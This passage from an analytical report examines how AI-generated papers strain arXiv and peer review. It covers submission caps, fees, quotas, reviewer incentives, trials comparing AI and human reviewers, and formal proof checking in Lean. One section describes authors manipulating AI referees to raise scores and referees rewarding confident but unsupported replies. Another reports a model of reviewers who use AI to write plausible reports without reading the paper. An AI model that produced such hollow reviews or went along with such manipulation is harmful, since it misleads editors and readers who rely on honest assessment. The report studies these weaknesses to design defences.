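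Estimates of this kind are observational, because researchers chose when to start using AI writing tools. Someone with three finished experiments to write up has more reason to try one than someone whose experiments have just failed, and would soon have produced more papers anyway. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* also cites Gartenberg and colleagues (2026) among the observational studies linking AI to rising output and submissions, and cautions that making papers easier to produce does not by itself prove that AI caused submissions to rise.

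If the estimates are roughly right, they can account for much of the increase but probably not all of it. If half of arXiv's authors had adopted AI between 2024 and 2026 and each had then written 50% more papers, submissions would have risen by 25%. Even if every author had adopted AI and written 89% more, the increase would have been slightly smaller than the 96% that arXiv recorded. The newest tools may raise output more than earlier ones did, since they can also run analyses and write code, or AI may have brought in people who did not write papers before.

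More papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. arXiv says it has received more thin, narrow papers and more "salami" papers, in which authors split one study into several articles (Gault, 2026). Kusumegi and colleagues found that more sophisticated prose went with a lower chance of later publication among manuscripts written with AI help, but a higher chance among those written without it.

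That reversal makes quick checks less reliable. Data & Society describes moderators who used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day and now face fluent papers without substance, which they often cannot spot without closer reading. AI therefore increases both the number of papers and the time moderators spend on each one. If submissions double and each check takes 50% longer, the total work triples.

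### arXiv's attempts to limit submissions

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in about a year. In autumn 2025 it stopped accepting review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. These papers need no new experiment, so they are among the easiest for AI to produce. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author. Previously an academic email address had been enough.

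In May arXiv announced one-year bans for authors whose papers contain unchecked AI output. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or leftover AI comments like an instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The high threshold protects honest authors from false accusations, but it also lets anyone who proofreads an empty AI-written paper avoid the ban.

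Since 1 October, arXiv has not allowed anyone to submit more than two papers in a calendar month or have more than three active submissions at once. The cap applies to all subjects. Rejected papers count towards it, because moderators have spent time on them, but papers that the author withdraws before arXiv announces them do not. Revisions of existing papers fall under a separate limit.

arXiv's argument for the cap is mainly about fairness. In a statement that Gault quotes, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Other people's good papers can wait for days or weeks as a result. Boboris adds that moderators had always restrained unusually prolific submitters, but that AI has removed the old practical limit on how fast someone could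 write. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out good practice for authors who use AI.

Avasthi objects that human capacity now limits how much science enters the record each month. Some researchers can use AI tools and automated laboratories to get from a question to a result in days, and they will reach that limit first. She would rather arXiv used machines to check whether a paper's methods support its claims and whether its statistics match the data. Papers linked to their raw data, code and version history could then move quickly, while papers without these could wait for a closer look.

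Avasthi also argues that the cap restricts the wrong people. If a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv could restrict them instead. A student posting several thesis chapters or a laboratory finishing three papers after two years of work now has to spread them out, and people may avoid submitting unusual work for fear of wasting a slot on a rejection. She notes that arXiv has promised to monitor and adjust the cap but has given no criteria for lifting it.

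Co-authors can avoid much of this, because arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it. Two members of the laboratory could submit all three papers in the same month. telescoper and Avasthi point out this loophole, and Avasthi adds that a paper mill, a business that sells fake or worthless papers, could rotate its submitters in the same way. The loophole eases the cap for honest teams, though not for researchers who work alone, and it also reduces the amount of moderators' time that the cap saves.

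In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total could rise because the cap limits how many papers each person submits, not how many arXiv receives. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would be enough to reach October's total. A single month cannot show whether the cap worked, because there might have been more submissions without it.

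The total has kept growing despite the cap, which counts against the strongest version of Avasthi's claim. Human bandwidth was also a limit before October, because moderators had to check each paper before it went public. If submissions exceed what moderators can check, authors will have to wait even without a cap. The cap at least makes the heaviest submitters bear more of that wait. Avasthi argues more persuasively that arXiv could shorten the wait for everyone by automating more of the checking. Boboris also presents better tools as the longer-term answer.

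## What happens to peer review when papers become cheap to produce?

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year, of which 100 are good. Its reviewers pass 80% of the good papers and 10% of the weak ones, and two reviewers read each paper. AI then triples the number of weak papers and changes nothing else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers submitted | 100 | 100 |
| Weak papers submitted | 900 | 2,700 |
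| Good papers accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Weak papers accepted | 90 | 270 |
| Share of accepted papers that are good | 47% | 23% |
| Reviewers' reports needed | 2,000 | 5,600 |

The share of good papers in the journal has halved, even though the reviewers are as accurate as before. To get back to 47%, they would have to pass only one weak paper in thirty instead of one in ten, while writing nearly three times as many reports. Without that improvement, the journal would also have to publish 350 papers instead of 170. If it had room for only 170 and drew them at random from the 350, about 39 would be good, roughly half as many as before.

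If AI tripled the good papers as well, the share would stay at 47% and the only problem would be the workload. Figures from one management journal look more like the lopsided case, where AI adds mainly weak papers. Lawford reports that submissions to *Organization Science* rose by 42% after the launch of ChatGPT, and that most of the increase came from manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text. Editors were much more likely to desk-reject those manuscripts, so the extra work fell mainly on editors rather than reviewers.

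### What effort used to tell an editor

Before AI, the work of writing a paper kept many weak ones from being submitted. Suppose an ambitious paper takes four months to write. A strong researcher expects publishing it to be worth six months of work because her claims will probably hold up, while a weak researcher expects it to be worth only three because his probably won't. Only the strong researcher writes the paper, so an editor who receives an ambitious paper has some evidence that its author is strong before anyone checks it.

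Now AI cuts the writing to about twelve days, and both researchers write the paper. The editor could demand more, such as extra experiments and longer appendices. To deter the weak researcher again, the paper would have to take him more than three months even with AI. If the work grows in proportion, reviewers would have to check about seven and a half times as much material.

Generative AI seems to have had a similar effect on hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), whom Achim cites, found that it made tailored job applications a weaker signal and left employers less able to identify stronger workers.

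### Achim's verification bottleneck

In Achim's model, researchers know how good their work is and choose its *scope*, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is. An editor sees the scope but not the quality, and announces in advance how much *review depth*, or intensity of scrutiny, a paper of each scope will get. She tries to establish as much knowledge as possible with the hours that reviewers offer, and reviewers offer more hours when they expect each hour to establish more knowledge.

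If the editor in the model could see quality, she would divide reviewers' hours so that an extra hour achieved the same on any paper. But she can't, and authors want deep review because it certifies their contribution, so reviewing ambitious papers deeply tempts weak researchers to write ambitious-looking ones. She therefore uses some of the reviewers' time to discourage imitation, giving ambitious papers less scrutiny than they merit and modest papers more. She also demands more scope than reviewers can check efficiently.

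As papers take less effort to write, imitation becomes harder to discourage. Achim proves that the reviewer time needed to preserve any fixed advantage for ambitious papers eventually exceeds any finite supply. The editor has to shrink the advantage, and in some cases she treats strong and weak papers alike. Beyond some level of technology, a given number of reviewer hours establishes no more knowledge than before, and possibly less, even though the editor makes the best decisions she can.

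Reviewers then withdraw. In the model they add hours until

C′(T) = φV/T,

where T is the total reviewer time, V is the knowledge it establishes, φ is how much reviewers care about that contribution, and C′(T) is what one more hour costs them in research or teaching. When V falls, the right-hand side falls and T has to fall too. Suppose the cost of another hour rises in proportion to the hours already given, and 10% more reviewer time would establish 5% more knowledge. A 3% loss of knowledge at fixed reviewer time then becomes a loss of about 4% once reviewers have cut back.

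The decline stops if the editor comes to treat every paper alike, because easier writing then can't further erode the distinction between strong and weak papers. It can go on indefinitely if reviewers save time by handling strong and weak papers differently, because the editor then has a reason to keep distinguishing them even as this keeps getting harder. Neither outcome requires a flood of papers, since the number of researchers in the model is fixed.

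The result reverses if the editor can observe quality directly. Making papers easier to write then increases both reviewer time and verified knowledge, or at worst leaves them unchanged. Anything that brings the editor closer to observing quality directly helps, such as an early check on a paper's methods that authors cannot game. Achim also assumes that AI does not make reviewing easier. Automatic checks of code or calculations would let reviewers do more in each hour, and in the model reviewers respond by offering at least as many hours as before.

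His assumption about reviewers' motives has some support. In a survey he cites (Tite and Schroter, 2007), a manuscript's expected contribution to its field was among the main reasons people gave for agreeing to review. But the totals don't clearly show the withdrawal he predicts. The number of accepted review invitations at ScholarOne journals stayed roughly flat between 2018 and 2025.

Some authors probably don't want deeper scrutiny. Someone with a shaky result would probably prefer a reviewer who skims. If so, reviewing ambitious papers in depth would deter weak researchers, and the editor could give strong work the attention it deserves without attracting imitators.

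Achim does not estimate where the threshold lies, so the model cannot show whether any journal has passed it. He also points out that society is not necessarily worse off overall when verified knowledge declines, because researchers save time on writing.

### When poor reviewing attracts more papers

Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, describe a different way for reviewing to deteriorate, and theirs does depend on volume. In the basic version of their model, an elite journal has room for a fixed share of all papers and a second journal publishes everything else. Authors have a rough idea of how good their own work is. They try the elite journal if

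chance of acceptance × value of acceptance ≥ cost of trying,

where the cost includes the delay in publishing elsewhere. If acceptance is worth five times the cost, anyone with at least a 20% chance submits.

When reviewing becomes less accurate, weaker papers have a better chance of acceptance relative to strong ones, so more of their authors submit. Suppose a journal has room for 20% of papers and acceptance is worth five times the effort of submitting. With the amount of noise in reviewers' scores that Bergstrom and Gross use to illustrate the model, just over half of authors submit. If the scores become twice as noisy, about two-thirds submit, which increases the reviewing load by roughly a fifth.

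The heavier load then makes reviewing less accurate, because editors have to ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to people who judge less well. As scores become even noisier, more authors take a chance on submitting. AI could start this cycle by adding papers or by reducing the effort each attempt takes. In the same illustration, if that effort were halved, nearly three-quarters of authors would submit even before the reviewing got any worse.

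Having several elite journals makes the problem larger, because a rejected author can try the next one. When reviews are noisy, the author learns little about the paper from a rejection and so has reason to keep submitting, and each attempt takes up more reviewers' time. In the model, desk rejection helps a single journal, as well as authors and readers. But journals that share reviewers will probably desk-reject too few papers, because each gets the full benefit of the reviews it requests while the burden on reviewers' time affects them all.

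Bergstrom and Gross think the cycle is unlikely to continue until every author submits everything. It normally settles at a heavier load and lower accuracy. The cycle also prolongs a temporary surge in submissions, because the poor reviewing caused by the surge keeps attracting papers after the original cause has gone. They suggest this as one explanation for why changes in reviewers' behaviour after the pandemic have persisted.

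In Bergstrom and Gross's model, enough good reviewers would restore accuracy and discourage speculative submissions. More reviewer hours would also help in Achim's model, but the editor would still spend some of them on the wrong papers.

Reviewers might also keep submitting reports but stop making an effort. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models reviewers who can use AI to write plausible reports without assessing the paper. In the model, once AI is good enough at this, reviewers' effort collapses suddenly instead of declining gradually. A journal could then receive as many reports as before, on time, but learn much less from them, and the usual figures on invitations and turnaround would not show the change.

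*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, finds good evidence that AI has scaled up the production and evaluation of papers. But single studies rarely document one of these cycles in full, from action to response. It is plausible that authors submit more speculatively because reviewing has worsened, but this is still an inference from theory.

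### Submission fees

A fee makes authors consider whether a paper is worth submitting. In the example of the journal with 2,700 weak papers, suppose acceptance is worth $5,000 to each author. Submitting a weak paper with a 10% chance of acceptance is then worth $500, and submitting a good one with an 80% chance is worth $4,000. A $600 fee would deter every weak submission and keep every good one. Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026), whose model Achim summarises, show that well-chosen fees can prevent the welfare losses from an AI-driven rise in submissions.

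The example assumes that authors know their chances, and many don't. In a survey at a large computer science conference that Lawford cites, the median author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 25% were accepted. An author who gives a weak paper a 40% chance would value the attempt at $2,000 and so pay the $600.

Actual fees are also lower than that. Fourie's census of 500 economics journals found that 113 charge for submission, with a median fee of $143. A fee of that size would deter an author with a 10% chance of acceptance only if acceptance were worth less than $1,430, which seems low for a paper that could help win a job. Fees have been rising, though. Among 66 journals that Fourie matched to a 2019 list, 23 had raised their fee and one had cut it.

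A fee can also shift reviewing work to other journals without reducing it. An author who skips an expensive journal and goes straight to a similar cheaper one uses just as many reviewers. In Fourie's model, a fee reduces the profession's reviewing work only if it leads some authors to give up sooner or to choose journals that ask for fewer reports.

Those cheaper journals may be under the most pressure. Fourie found that 68% of the top fifty economics journals charged fees, compared with 2% of the bottom fifty. Dahl reports that submissions across ScholarOne are growing fastest at the smallest and least selective journals. Fees at top journals could push even more papers towards the less selective ones.

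Bergstrom and Gross suspect that a journal charging more than its rivals would lose its best authors, who would be accepted anyway and gain little from having fewer competitors. The economics census casts some doubt on this, since most top journals charge and remain at the top. That may be because most of their direct competitors also charge, and a journal that charged alone might fare worse.

A fee is hardest on authors who have no grant or university to pay it. Oldford and colleagues (2023), whom Fourie cites, found that fees narrow the choice of journals for less well-funded researchers in accounting and finance. Waivers can help, and 88 of the journals in the census offer them to authors in low-income countries. But waivers also bring back some of the submissions the fee was meant to discourage, and a student at a poorly funded university in a rich country may not qualify.

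Long waits put some authors off, so a journal that used AI to decide in a week instead of six months would attract more submissions. It would need to charge more to keep the number of submissions from rising.

In Achim's model, a flat fee also fails to stop weak researchers from presenting modest projects as ambitious ones, because it affects only whether they submit. He shows that a fee that rises with a project's scope could stop this, and in his example with two types of researcher, it completely undoes the damage once writing is easy enough. Such a fee would be hard on someone with a large, sound project and no money. The fees journals charge today are typically flat.

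### Quotas

A quota forces authors to choose between their papers, and Lawford works out what that choice is worth. Suppose an author's papers vary evenly in quality between 0 and 1, and the author may submit K of M papers. The average expected quality of the papers submitted is

1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1)).

An author with two slots and four papers to choose from submits papers with an average quality of 0.70. If AI lets the author write ten papers, the average rises to 0.86, and the journal still receives two. Without the quota, the journal could receive all ten, with an average quality of 0.50.

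A fee that produced the same number of submissions would do slightly better, at 0.90, if it deterred every author equally, because an author with five excellent papers could send them all and one with none could send nothing. But a $600 fee would deter some authors much less than others. Well-funded researchers would pay to submit mediocre papers, while poorer researchers would hold back good ones. In Lawford's simplest case, the quota does better once sensitivity to the fee varies between authors by more than about 15% of its average. Real differences in research budgets are surely larger than that.

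The quota works only if authors can tell which of their papers are best, and the evidence is encouraging. Su and colleagues (2026), whom Lawford cites, report that authors' rankings of their own papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Authors can apparently rank their papers quite well even while overestimating all of them.

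Journals have adopted several versions:

- *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* introduced an annual quota in July 2026, after its submissions had tripled in a year. Its editors had seen many people submit four to six papers within a week or two.
- *The Accounting Review* allows each author eight new submissions in any 24 months.
- The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will allow three a year from January 2027, of which no more than two may end in desk rejection.

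These rules are too recent for their effects to be clear. Early signs elsewhere are mixed. The total at arXiv kept growing in the first month of its cap, and *California Management Review* had to add a fee to its caps.

A quota hurts productive teams with many good papers, and may hurt their junior members too. If each paper counts against all its authors, a senior scientist with three slots a year has to choose which students get them, and may turn down a collaboration to save a slot. If a paper counts only against the person who submits it, co-authors can take turns submitting, as they can at arXiv. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* uses a formula meant to handle shared authorship more fairly.

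A quota would also do little for the journal in the opening example if the extra 1,800 weak papers came from 1,800 people submitting one each.

### Paying reviewers

Bergstrom and Gross argue that paying reviewers would let journals maintain review quality as submissions grew, and so break the cycle. They report that modest payments have sped up reviewing in recent experiments, at least in the short run.

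Faster reports are weaker evidence than they seem that paying reviewers increases the total number of reviews, because reviewers may just do the paying journal's reports first. Journals that don't pay would then wait longer, and the total might not rise. An experiment at one journal cannot rule that out.

Submission fees could finance the payments. If a journal passed on all its fee income, Fourie shows, each report would earn

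fee / (share of papers sent out × reports per paper).

With the median fee of $143, a reviewer would get $143 per report if editors sent out half of papers and got two reports on each. If they sent out only a fifth, a reviewer would get about $358 per report, but most of that money would come from authors whose papers were never reviewed. Those authors would be the clearest losers. The journal could instead raise the money from readers or subscribers. Non-profit journals would find it hardest to absorb the cost.

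Payment could also reduce the supply of good reviews. Once reviews are paid, people who review out of duty may decide that their time is worth more than the journal offers. Bergstrom and Gross warn that journals probably couldn't return to volunteer reviewing afterwards. They mention prizes for the best reviews as another option, which would reward effort more directly than a flat payment. Achim objects that paying by the report or by the hour rewards neither care nor thoroughness. Either method would also pay a reviewer who had AI write the report and never read the paper.

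### Separate tracks

*AI and Publication Commons* (Atasu, 2026) models a top journal where AI-assisted papers crowd out reviewing capacity. If the journal can tell which papers used AI, it can achieve the best possible outcome in the model by charging for both submission and AI use and paying its reviewers.

One proposal for journals that can't tell whether a paper is AI-assisted is to offer two review tracks, one of them for AI-assisted papers with AI-assisted review. Authors would choose their own track, and would do so honestly because the tracks differ in perceived value and because some authors may prefer noisier reviewing.

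As a hypothetical example, suppose an ordinary publication is worth 10 to an author and one in the AI track is worth 4. A weaker author with a 10% chance of acceptance under ordinary review and a 50% chance under the noisier AI review would expect 1 from the ordinary track and 2 from the AI track, and so would choose the AI track. A stronger author with chances of 80% and 60% would expect 8 and 2.4, and so would choose the ordinary track.

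In this example, though, the authors sort themselves by how good they think their papers are. A strong researcher who used AI throughout would still choose the ordinary track. If most strong researchers did this, readers would come to associate the AI track with weak work, and a good AI-assisted paper would be taken less seriously because its author was open about using AI. Atasu's case for the tracks rests on a model, and a trial at a real journal is needed to test whether authors choose as it predicts.

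### Using fewer reviews

Journals could also ask less of the reviewers they have. Accepted papers often go through two or more rounds of review, and Bergstrom and Gross suggest that editors judge more of the revisions themselves. When an author takes a rejected paper elsewhere, the first journal could pass on its reports so that the next editor doesn't have to start over. But one careless report would then hurt the paper at the next journal too.

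Using fewer reviewers per paper would save more time. In the two-stage system that Arbuzov and colleagues propose, each full review given to the finalists adds an average of 0.6 hours per submission. Their simulation ranks papers just as well with one or two full reviews as with three, so a single review would cut the total from about 3.4 hours per submission to 2.2. They still keep three because the simulation assumes every paper matches its summary, which real papers may not, and because three reviewers can settle a disputed flaw by majority. They suggest that the first conference to try the system count how often full reviewers reject a finalist, then decide whether the extra reviews are worth the time.

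## Can AI and automatic proof checking take over reviewing?

AI can already do much of the checking in peer review, and in mathematics a program can settle whether a proof is correct. AI is weaker at judging how much a result matters and what a particular field accepts as good practice, so journals still need experts for those judgements.

A reviewer checks that a paper's references are real and relevant, that the statistics and code are right, and that any proofs hold. She also judges whether the evidence supports the paper's claims and whether those claims are important enough for the journal. Machines could save her a lot of time on the checks even if they could never make those judgments.

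### References, statistics and code

Publishers have automated some routine checks since at least the 2010s. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists tools that parse a paper's references, look for statistical irregularities and compare the text with published work to detect plagiarism. Most of these tools apply fixed rules. They seldom report a problem that isn't there, but they miss anything the rules don't cover.

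Language models can look for a wider range of mistakes than rule-based programs can. A rule-based program can recalculate a figure from the numbers in a table, while a model may detect that the authors counted ten measurements of one mouse as ten mice. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected scientists' comments on AI-written reviews. The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers' grasp of statistics and methods, and next most often the fact that they read the authors' code.

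When reviewing one physics paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 compared an equation in the text with the code and found that readers couldn't tell which of two versions the authors had run. None of the other reviewers had checked this. The expert who rated the criticism was impressed and admitted that reading code takes too long to do regularly.

### AI and human reviewers on the same papers

Those comments come from a May 2026 study in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences and had appeared in *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them in *Nature Communications*. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' reviewers, and the rest came from three AI reviewers built on GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers read each manuscript as it stood before peer review,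 along with its code and supplementary files if the authors had supplied them. They could also search the web, but not the publisher's site.

A scientist from the paper's subfield judged whether each criticism was correct. The scientist rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2 and, for those of at least marginal significance, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

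| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer. But their correct criticisms tended to be more important, so GPT-5.2 had the largest share of criticisms that passed all three tests. The other two did not clearly differ from the best human on that measure.

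The shares probably overstate how well the AI reviewers did, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper. The human reviewers had no limit and made about nine on average. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter test for AI, but it must also have raised the average quality of the AI reviewers' criticisms, since a reviewer limited to five will leave out minor points such as typos. The best human reviewers made about twice as many criticisms that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2 did. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's at least as highly as the best human's on 48.6% of papers.

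Every paper in the study was eventually published, so the results don't show whether AI would recognise a paper that a journal ought to reject. The scientists also disagreed among themselves about importance. Two who rated the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was.

The most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they did not know a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. That was true, but the expert explained that the CERN research team keeps this material internally and isn't expected to publish it. An outsider might reasonably want the field to change that practice, but following it isn't a flaw in one paper.

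AI reviewers also flagged things as missing when they were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality study for not correcting a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation. Better handling of long documents should reduce this kind of error. Scientific norms may be harder for AI to learn because scientists often don't write them down.

Kim and colleagues turned the ratings into an automated test for newer models, with an AI system as the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 scored no better overall than the earlier versions, partly because of the five-criticism limit. When GPT-5.4 was allowed up to 15 criticisms, it found 42% of the human reviewers' best points, up from 27%, and about 95% of its criticisms still passed.

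### Three AI reviews are not three opinions

If AI reviews are this good and cost very little, a journal might consider replacing a paper's three human reviewers with three AI reviewers. The main argument against this is that AI reviewers tend to make the same points.

Kim and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. They then estimated how often a pair made the same point about the same part of the paper. The overlap was 21.0% between two AI reviewers and 3.1% between two humans. (A more detailed analysis in the same paper gives 20.9% and 3.4%.)

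Two AI reviews with four criticisms each form 16 pairs, of which 21%, or about three, match, so the second review adds perhaps one new point. Two human reviews with nine criticisms each form 81 pairs, of which two or three match, so the second review adds six or seven new points. The match rate is higher for AI reviews partly because they are shorter. But if two four-point reviews shared a quarter of their points, as human reviews roughly do, only about 6% of the pairs would match.

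Overlap matters most when reviewers miss something. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of missing a fatal flaw, three who err independently will all miss it about 6% of the time, while three who always make the same mistakes will all miss it 40% of the time. An editor with three favourable AI reviews could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

A rejected author can now hope for a fairer reading at another journal. If most journals used the same AI model, a mistaken objection to a good paper would recur at each of them. More consistent reviewing would at least discourage authors from submitting papers on the off chance of acceptance.

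A single AI reviewer working with humans avoids most of this. An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer made, about the same as another human did (25.8%). No human reviewer raised about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms, and 82% of those were correct. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46.3% of the humans' points. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI would therefore lose little, but replacing all three would lose about half of the humans' points.

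### The AAAI-26 trial

A system built on GPT-5 wrote the AI reviews that AAAI-26 added to its human ones, according to Verma. It assessed each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate passes. It could search the literature and run code to test the mathematics. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, the system produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day, for less than $1 each. If a human review takes two hours, as one estimate for NeurIPS suggests, an additional human review of every paper would have taken about 46,000 hours.

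The organisers asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points, was for finding technical errors. Respondents rated human reviews better on the other three, judging that AI reviews put more emphasis on minor issues, contained more technical errors and gave slightly more unhelpful advice. 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. The survey was voluntary, respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and authors were more enthusiastic than committee members.

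Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to find, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

An additional AI review that seldom changes anyone's mind saves reviewers no work. Many respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long. If two human reviewers per paper each spent ten minutes reading its AI review, they would spend more than 7,600 hours in total across the conference. AAAI would save time only if AI replaced some of the human reviews or made them quicker to write.

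The organisers also tested the system on altered papers from the previous year's conference, in which a language model had planted 783 weaknesses. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a simpler system that used a single prompt. The full system found 76% of the errors in correctness and 75% of the weaknesses in experiments, but only 45% of the problems with a paper's significance. Another AI system judged whether each review had found the weakness, so the exact percentages are less certain than the ranking.

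### Deciding what to accept

AAAI's system gave no scores or recommendations. An experiment by Verma and his colleagues suggests that leaving them out was wise. They asked six OpenAI models to review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, following the conference's guidelines. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini accepted nearly all of them. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds, while the conference's real acceptance rate was under 25%.

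The researchers had not given the models a target acceptance rate, and a conference could easily correct for leniency by accepting only the quarter of papers with the highest AI scores. This would work only if the AI ranked papers well, which is much harder to test than leniency because there is no agreed ranking to compare it with. Two human committees at NeurIPS disagreed on about half of the accepted papers, so an AI reviewer could often disagree with one committee and still judge papers as well as the other did.

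AI scores might still be useful for the very best and worst submissions. If a model reliably ranked the worst fifth at the bottom, reviewers would have a fifth fewer papers to read, and nobody would need to trust the model on borderline papers. But a model that accepts nearly everything gives an editor very little help even in identifying the worst papers.

### Writing for an AI reviewer

Authors who know that an AI system will judge their paper can write it to score well or to mislead the system. Wang and colleagues tested two AI referees on papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and measured how particular changes affected the scores. The referees favoured authors from prestigious institutions, marked down cautious writing and were swayed by authors' confident replies even when these contained no evidence. Wang and colleagues also cite studies in which deliberate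 manipulation raised AI review scores and changed submissions' rankings.

The penalty for caution is worrying even if nobody cheats. An author who admits that a result might not hold in older patients could score lower than one who leaves this out, and authors would soon learn to leave it out. Human reviewers have biases too, but an author cannot test a draft beforehand on the people who will review it. With a widely available AI model, an author can keep revising until the score improves.

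Journals have several defences. Hiding authors' names and institutions, as AAAI did, removes most of the advantage of prestige. Wang and colleagues favour tying every AI judgement to specific evidence and leaving disputed or high-impact decisions to people. If the AI gives no score, as in AAAI's system, authors have no score to inflate directly, although a misleadingly favourable review could still influence the people who read it.

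Conferences can also ban AI from reviewing, as the ICML conference did in 2025 on confidentiality grounds. But Verma cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI tools while reviewing. Bans therefore seem unlikely to keep AI out, and a reviewer who secretly pastes a paper into a chatbot has none of the safeguards a conference could build into its own system.

### AI review for simpler studies

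In Texas A&M University's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (December 2026), the university's public health researchers Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson suggest that journals let AI alone review simpler studies, such as one-off surveys and systematic reviews. Human experts would assess experiments, studies that follow people over time, and other complex work. The AI-reviewed papers would carry a label or appear in a companion journal.

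The journal would run a closed AI system that did not keep manuscripts, and authors would have to consent to its use. People would also review a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers to check for mistakes by the system.

Rechecking such a sample would expose a bad system more easily than a slightly flawed one. Suppose AI reviews 1,000 papers a year and people recheck 50. If the AI missed a serious flaw in 10% of the 1,000, the sample should contain about five of those papers. If it missed one in only 1%, there is a 60% chance that the sample contains none, although ten flawed papers have been published. That might be an acceptable tradeoff for cutting the human reviewing of these studies by 95%.

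Sorting papers by type of study has a practical advantage over asking authors whether they used AI, because an editor can see what type of study a paper reports. But a study with a simple design can still have high stakes. Doctors may rely on a systematic review to choose a treatment, so a mistake in one could do more harm than a mistake in a complicated laboratory experiment. Maddock and Patterson accept that committees would value AI-reviewed papers less and intend this to reward more demanding research, though researchers who produce good surveys may object.

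### What a formal proof guarantees

AI can also find errors in mathematical arguments written in ordinary language. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) describes a case, reported by Google in February, in which an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think examined a preprint that claimed a major breakthrough in cryptography. The model found that the preprint's definition required a property to hold in every case, but its construction guaranteed the property only with very high probability. The initial human reviewers had missed this flaw, which invalidated the result.

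The researchers had told the model to write a review, check its own criticisms for hallucinations and then refine them. After the model pointed out the mismatch, an expert could compare the two passages far more quickly than she could have found it by reading the whole paper. When a model finds no flaw, the proof may still be wrong, but a formal proof can settle whether the result holds.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Mathematicians usually do this checking with a program, and the most popular one is Lean.

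Take the claim that the sum of any two even numbers is even. Someone first has to define "even" for Lean, for example by saying that a whole number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. The proof then goes as follows:

1. If a and b are even, then a = k + k and b = m + m for some whole numbers k and m.
2. Therefore a + b = (k + k) + (m + m).
3. Rearranging gives a + b = (k + m) + (k + m), so a + b is even.

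Lean accepts the last step only if it follows from the rules of addition. If the author writes k − m by mistake, the check fails.

A proof's author may use any program to find the steps, including an unreliable AI model, because a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the finished proof. Lecture notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only part that people have to trust. The kernel can contain bugs, and people have already found one, so checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel would give extra protection.

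Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose an author wants to prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even, but writes "some two even numbers" instead. The example 2 + 2 = 4 proves that statement, and Lean correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem is almost worthless.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example of the opposite mistake, a statement that claims too much. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean accidentally allows zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but would never accept a proof of it. People can therefore discover this kind of mistake when every attempted proof fails, but a statement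 that claims too little can go unnoticed.

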